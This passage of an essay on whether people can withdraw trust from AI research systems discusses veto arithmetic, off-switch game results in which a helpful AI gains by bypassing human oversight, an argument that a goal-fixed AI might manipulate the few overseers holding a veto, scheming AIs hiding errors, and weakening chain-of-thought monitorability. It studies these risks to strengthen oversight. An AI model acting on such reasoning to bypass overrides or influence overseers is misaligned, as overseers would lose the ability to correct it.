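- saved copies of each model from before it trained on another AI's output
- old versions of any tool that the AI has repaired

Several designs for AI-run research include similar records. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) calls for records of where evidence came from, intermediate states that people can recover, and clear boundaries between what the model, its tools and people did. *Symposium* (2026) keeps a permanent history of the research separate from the agents that use it, so replacing an agent leaves the history intact. There is also some evidence that good records make errors easier to find. In tests in *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), AI auditors were more accurate on work saved with regular checkpoints and a record of its origins than on the output of other research systems.

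The links between decisions are the easiest records to neglect, because nobody needs them while the AI is trusted. A researcher who cites a closed case in a report can add its number in seconds, but someone trying to work out two years later which cases the report relied on might need days. The developer could have software reject any report or training set that uses the AI's verdicts without listing them.

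If the raw logs have expired, the team can only redo the tests (if the old models still exist) or leave the cases in quarantine.

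## Whether trust can still be withdrawn when people can no longer judge the work

Rechecking a closed case works because a researcher who spends two hours with the raw logs can usually tell whether the AI was right. Researchers may not always be able to do this. Suppose that in a few years the AI closes a case with a 40-page argument that the tested model's behaviour is harmless, and the argument relies on concepts the AI devised itself. After three researchers spend a week on it, one is convinced, one isn't, and one can't follow it.

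The evaluation gap is how far the difficulty of an AI's work exceeds what people can reliably judge. It widens as the AI takes on harder work and as people lose skill through lack of practice. Some hard work leaves no gap. For example, software can check a formal proof that no person could have found, though somebody still has to judge whether the theorem is relevant to a model's safety.

### Stopping, knowing and replacing

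People will probably keep the ability to stop an AI longer than the other parts of revocability, since they can shut down a server without understanding the research running on it. But they may no longer be able to confirm that everything has stopped. A check for leftover jobs covers only the systems on the operator's list, and if an AI built most of those systems, people may not know whether the list is complete. They may also hesitate to stop an AI when they can't predict what else will stop working.

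Knowing when to stop the AI gets harder much sooner. The triage team's trigger of two wrong closures in a month fires in 23% of months if the AI's error rate is 5% and auditors recognise every error. If they recognise only 30% of the errors, it fires in about 3% of months, or once in nearly three years. The auditors would still complete all 18 audits, so a rule that counts audits would not detect the problem. Some triggers, such as a change of model or a gap in the logs, don't require anyone to judge the AI's work, so they keep working however hard that work becomes to judge.

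Finding an alternative becomes difficult too. People can't take over work they can't follow, and an older model that people once understood may not be able to do it either. The developer could bring in another company's model of similar ability, but would then have to judge that model's work. If the old AI and its replacement disagree about a 40-page argument, researchers who couldn't assess the argument will struggle to decide which is right. They can still stop the work altogether, but the more they depend on it, the more they lose by stopping.

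### What a human veto is worth

Suppose people can overrule the AI on each decision. Let e be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, and L the loss when a wrong decision takes effect. People overrule a share s of the wrong decisions and, by mistake, a share f of the right ones. Each needless override costs C. The average value of the veto per decision is

esL − (1 − e)fC

The first term is the loss that people prevent, and the second is the cost of their false alarms. If e is 2%, L is 100 and C is 5, reviewers who catch 80% of the errors and wrongly overrule 10% of the right decisions make the veto worth

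0.02 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.98 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.11

As the work gets harder, the reviewers might catch only 30% of the errors and wrongly overrule 20% of the right decisions. The veto is then worth

0.02 × 0.3 × 100 − 0.98 × 0.2 × 5 = −0.38

The reviewers still do better than chance, since they are 1.5 times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one. But with these losses, they would have to be about 2.5 times as likely for their overruling to do more good than harm.

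| Reviewers | AI's error rate (e) | Loss from an error (L) | Value of the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 80%, wrongly overrule 10% | 2% | 100 | +1.11 |
| Catch 30%, wrongly overrule 20% | 2% | 100 | −0.38 |
| Catch 80%, wrongly overrule 10% | 0.5% | 100 | −0.10 |
| Catch 30%, wrongly overrule 20% | 2% | 1,000 | +5.02 |

The third row shows that a veto can lose its value even if the reviewers get no worse at judging decisions. When the AI makes a quarter as many errors, the reviewers have fewer errors to catch and slightly more right decisions to overrule by mistake. For the veto to be useful, they would have to be about ten times as likely to overrule a wrong decision as a right one.

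In the last row, the developer should not let the AI make this decision at all, because blocking every decision would be worth 15.1, about three times as much as using poor reviewers. Those reviewers seem valuable because errors are so harmful.

The formula also leaves out the reviewers' time. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) uses a more elaborate model that subtracts one penalty for asking a person and another for the person's oversight. If we subtracted 1 for each review in the example, the good reviewers' veto would be worth only 0.11.

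A developer that abolished the veto because of a negative result would be assuming that it knows the AI's error rate, e, which is hard to measure when people can't judge the work. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the AI is really wrong 30% of the time. Averaged over both possibilities, even the poor reviewers' veto is worth slightly more than nothing (+0.05). That is no longer true if the AI is scheming and takes care to make only errors that people are likely to overlook. If the reviewers would catch just 5% of those errors, the average falls to −0.32.

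### Why a helpful AI might bypass its off switch

So far the AI has accepted every override. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an AI would have reason to accept one. In their game, an AI wants whatever benefits a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either lets it act or switches it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the game describes any choice about whether to refer a decision to a person. It therefore also fits an AI deciding whether to close a case itself or send it to a person.

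If the person is perfectly rational, the AI never loses by waiting, because the person will switch it off only when the action would be harmful, and the AI doesn't want to cause harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the AI strictly gains by waiting whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

People who make mistakes weaken this reason. An action from the veto example gains 5 if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong, and the AI believes there is a 2% chance that it is wrong. Acting at once is worth

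0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9

The AI gains 1.11 by waiting for the good reviewers, which is worth 4.01, and loses 0.38 by waiting for the poor reviewers, which is worth 2.52. These numbers match the earlier ones because an AI whose only goal is to benefit people has exactly as much reason to keep the veto as they do. When the evaluation gap makes the veto harmful on average, this AI has a reason to bypass it.

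Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. Giving the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler couldn't tell whether it was driving badly. For an AI whose estimate of an action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that the gain from waiting is

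σ² × (how strongly approval depends on the action's value) − |μ| × (chance of being overruled)

The AI therefore has more reason to wait if it is unsure about the action and people's approval follows the action's real value. If approval becomes random, the first term is zero and the AI can only lose by waiting. Designers can't solve this by making the AI as unsure as possible, because an AI with too little confidence in its own estimates is ineffective.

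The formal model assumes more reliable human judgment than the veto example does, with people erring mostly when little is at stake. Under its rule, someone who wrongly blocks 20% of the actions that gain 5 would stop virtually every action that loses 100, so the veto would still be worth having. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, likewise model people who choose almost at random between options of similar value but reliably when the difference is large. They confirm that the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what people want. When work is hard to supervise, people can misjudge the most important cases as easily as the trivial ones, and these models then overstate the AI's reason to wait.

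Perfectly rational people can have the same problem if the AI knows things they don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that helps someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the AI knows which system its code was written for. New code crashes the old system, but old code merely fails on the new one. If the AI always asks first, the expected gain is 1. If it asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, the expected gain is 1.75, so the best policy for both of them includes bypassing the person.

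Garber and colleagues also prove that an AI never needs to ask a person if it already knows everything relevant that the person knows. A wide evaluation gap comes close to this case. Giving people more information doesn't reliably help either, because in some of the paper's games the best policy then has the AI ask less often.

*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) considers an AI that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. For such an AI, any chance that people will overrule it makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. A goal of promoting human welfare would rule out killing people, but it might not rule out influencing the few who hold the veto so that they never use it, which would leave people with only formal authority. If the AI adds up the welfare of eight billion people, harm to ten overseers affects about one part in 800 million of the total.

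Clark's result depends on that way of adding up welfare, and on the harm being limited to the overseers. Clark also accepts that the result doesn't apply to an AI that is unsure of its goal or that values being corrected, and that nobody has settled whether today's systems hold goals in this way.

An AI that accepts correction only when it calculates that doing so is beneficial may therefore not accept it once people are poor judges of its work. A corrigible AI has to accept an override even when it calculates that the override is a mistake. The triage team could test for this by deliberately overruling some correct closures and checking that the AI complies, reports its disagreement and doesn't look for another way to close the case. A scheming AI might comply during the test, but a failure would be a clear reason to withdraw the grant.

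### Errors that no reviewer catches

Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect the gap to widen. More capable agents will produce more experiments, and more elaborate ones that take longer to understand, so reviewers will be under pressure to read quickly. A misaligned model will also have more ways to misbehave, all of which a safety assessment will have to rule out. Eventually, the case for a model's safety may rest on new concepts, or on patterns an agent has learned from far more data than anyone could read. People may then be unable to follow the argument well enough to find its mistakes.

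Training on human approval already favours errors that people miss, and some of these may be in places nobody thinks to check. For example, models can recognise an author from subtle clues in a text, so a test written by an AI might reveal its purpose to the model being tested even if a human reader sees nothing wrong with it.

These arguments explain why errors could escape review, but Bowkis and colleagues have not measured how often this happens. To find out, they suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, also with an agent's help, tries to find them. The result would mean little if the planted errors didn't resemble real ones.

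For now, people catch much misbehaviour because models often state their intentions in their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out before acting. This evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studies two warning signs: how well a model reasons without writing anything down, and how well it can control what its written reasoning shows. Better pretraining improves the first ability, and later reinforcement learning can improve the second. OpenAI calls both signs imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor this way as they become more intelligent.

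The UK AI Security Institute had warned about this in May 2026. Its report, introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, drew on 25 expert interviews and covered audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents. The institute has since tracked the relevant properties in its tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that overseers typically have one AI monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning.

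The evidence concerns whether a monitor catches an AI doing something undesirable, which is a narrower question than whether the AI's research is correct. But if people can't judge a safety argument directly, they might still check whether the AI that wrote it was trying to mislead them, and its written reasoning is one of the few places to look.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower danger. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and take part. As AI takes over more of these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no AI tries to seize power. Each company or government gains by relying on AI a little more, and when people lose influence in one area, they find it harder to resist losing it in others. For example, people who no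 longer earn much may have less influence over the laws that could protect them.

A safety team could lose influence in the same way. As long as a company needs its researchers to produce safety assessments, they can delay a release by refusing to sign. Once an AI writes the assessments and the researchers can't find fault with them, a refusal looks like obstruction. The researchers would still have the formal right to suspend the AI, but executives would have less reason to accept their decision. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is theoretical, so it can't be used to predict how fast this would happen. The right law could slow it, for instance by making a release illegal without a human signature, but such a law would protect little if people signed whatever the AI wrote.

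### AIs that help people correct them

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful, because he thinks a corrigible AI would help people fix its flaws. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, a blog post responding to him, quotes his reasoning. An ordinary agent prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it has learned a distorted version of what people want, the distortion will probably persist. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't yet share them perfectly. Christiano compares this to a basin, where anything that starts near enough to the bottom rolls towards it.

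Such a basin exists only if each generation removes flaws faster than it adds them. Suppose an AI's flaw is scored from 0, for perfectly corrigible, to 1, for accepting no correction. Each generation multiplies the last one's flaw by r and adds 0.02. If r is 0.6, the flaw settles at 0.05. If r is 1.1, a flaw that starts at 0.05 reaches about 0.45 after ten generations. But after one generation, a flaw that starts at 0.05 is still 0.05 in the first case and only 0.075 in the second, and people may be unable to measure so small a difference.

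Another blog post, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, disputes this picture, arguing that under the original idea of corrigibility, nothing pulls an AI towards being more corrigible. Corrigibility instead lets engineers keep fixing the AI's other properties. This matters a great deal when people can't judge the work, because engineers can fix only what they can see is wrong.

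Greenblatt's "Basin of Good Deference," described in a Redwood Research essay, requires AIs to be corrigible, and also wise and competent enough to avoid catastrophic choices. They must improve these qualities in their successors faster than rising capability alone would. If the AIs start well, he thinks they have perhaps a more than 90% chance of managing the risks with a lead of only a month or so over outside dangers. Getting that good start is the hard part. Making later handovers go well is a task on which people can't effectively check the AI's work. He expects people to move to full deference once the AIs are safely in the basin, because human work would quickly become too slow to compete.

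In both basins, people can still correct the AI only because it lets them. A corrigible AI would obey an order to stop and report the faults it found in itself, which helps with two parts of revocability, but it couldn't report a mistake it hadn't noticed. If people were wrong to think it corrigible, they would have little other protection. The basins therefore mostly replace revocability with trust in the AI's willingness to be corrected.

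Greenblatt mentions that, if there is no such basin, people could take the more cautious course of deferring to AIs only on tasks other than making further deference go well. People would then still decide how to train and approve successors. This would preserve more of their ability to withdraw trust, but those decisions are among the hardest for people to judge.

### AI help with judging AI

AI could also narrow the gap by helping people judge its work. In debate, one of the best-known proposals, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a person decides who is right. Each AI has a reason to attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the person may have to judge only that step. For example, one AI might claim that a 40-page argument for closing a case fails because of an assumption on page 12, and the researcher could read that page closely.

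If debate helped the poor reviewers catch 60% of errors instead of 30%, and cut their false alarms from 20% to 10%, the value of their veto would rise from −0.38 to +0.71. This would restore some of people's ability to withdraw trust, because they would know more about when to stop the AI and wouldn't have to trust either debater.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people could judge a whole safety assessment by breaking it into smaller questions. This helps only if the smaller questions are easier to judge, and some are still hard, such as what an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model shows about the next real model. People also have to combine the answers. Debate treats a claim as a chain of deductions, but a safety assessment combines uncertain pieces of evidence that may share a flaw, so a judge could decide every piece correctly and still be badly overconfident about the whole.

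Developers can test methods for judging an AI's work on questions that experts can answer and other people can't. Non-experts judge the work with the help of a debate, for example, and experts then check their verdicts. A method that fails this test is unlikely to help experts judge work beyond their own ability. A method that passes might still fail on that harder work, and nobody could check the verdicts to find out.

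Simpler aids may help a little. Bowkis and colleagues mention choosing and training judges carefully, making agents point out their most important decisions, and having experts deliberate in a structured way. They expect these aids to be insufficient because human judgment has limits that no procedure removes.

A developer could instead train an AI on work people can check and hope that its skill carries over to work they can't. For example, it could train the AI to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design a test that reveals whether a new model is honest. But if people can't judge the new test, they can't tell whether the skill carried over. Without a reliable theory of when skills carry over, the developer would be trusting the training rather than human judgment of the work.

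### Other models as judges

The developer could have an independently trained model review the AI's decisions. Suppose this model catches 70% of the errors and wrongly blocks 5% of the right decisions. With the numbers from the veto example, its veto is worth about 1.16, slightly more than the good human reviewers' veto. If it shares half of the AI's blind spots and catches only 35% of the errors, its veto is still worth about 0.46.

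Letting people keep their own veto as well can make the result worse. Suppose reviewers who judge the work poorly can also block any decision the second model lets through, and their mistakes are independent of its mistakes. The combined value falls from 1.16 to about 0.40, because the second model has already caught most of the errors and the reviewers mainly add false alarms. The better the second model is, the stronger the case for dropping the human veto. The developer would then rely on two AIs instead of one, which is safer only if they don't fail on the same decisions.

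People can use a second model and still keep the power to withdraw trust if they stop reviewing individual decisions and set rules for the arrangement as a whole. The AI's grant of authority could lapse when two models from different companies disagree on more than an agreed share of cases, or when either misses several planted errors. Decisions would then return to people or halt, and nobody would need to judge which model was right. This requires at least one of the models to report honestly, but it doesn't require the distrusted AI to cooperate. The rule would miss any error the models shared, and it would be of little use if the company depended too heavily on the AI to let the grant lapse.

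### Waiting before a stronger model helps

Slower progress would give people time to judge one generation of AI before the next arrives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued that companies should slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined possible legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself.

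At 360 audits a month, a 90-day wait would allow about 1,080 audits. If all of them were clean and auditors catch every error, the error rate would be below 0.3% with 95% confidence. That limit depends heavily on the share of errors auditors catch.

| Waiting period | Audits | Upper bound if auditors catch every error | Upper bound if they catch 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 168 | 1.8% | 6.0% |
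| 60 days | 720 | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| 90 days | 1,080 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

If auditors could not recognise any of the errors, no waiting period would be long enough. Waiting would then help only if people used the time to develop better ways to judge the work, and 90 days is short for that.

The proposal would also solve only part of the triage team's problem. The rule restricts using a new model to improve capabilities, so a company could still let that model sort anomalies or write a safety assessment on its first day. To get the full benefit, a developer would have to apply the same wait to safety decisions. The previous model could continue doing this work in the meantime, so an alternative would be ready if the new one failed.

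The forecaster Eli Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These estimates are the middle values of very wide ranges, and they generously assume that companies would apply the wait to every small improvement from January 2027.

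Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, which would probably require an international agreement because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. This disagreement matters for revocability because the two plans give people very different amounts of time to learn to judge AI's work. If people need years to learn this, a 90-day wait per model will leave them further behind with each generation.

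A waiting period preserves revocability while it lasts, whether or not the AI is willing to be corrected. People keep a model they have already tested, and the new one can't yet help build a successor they understand even less. But when the period ends, somebody has to decide whether to trust the new model. If people still can't judge its work, the developer can extend the wait, keep the new model away from decisions nobody can check, or trust it without knowing whether it deserves that trust.
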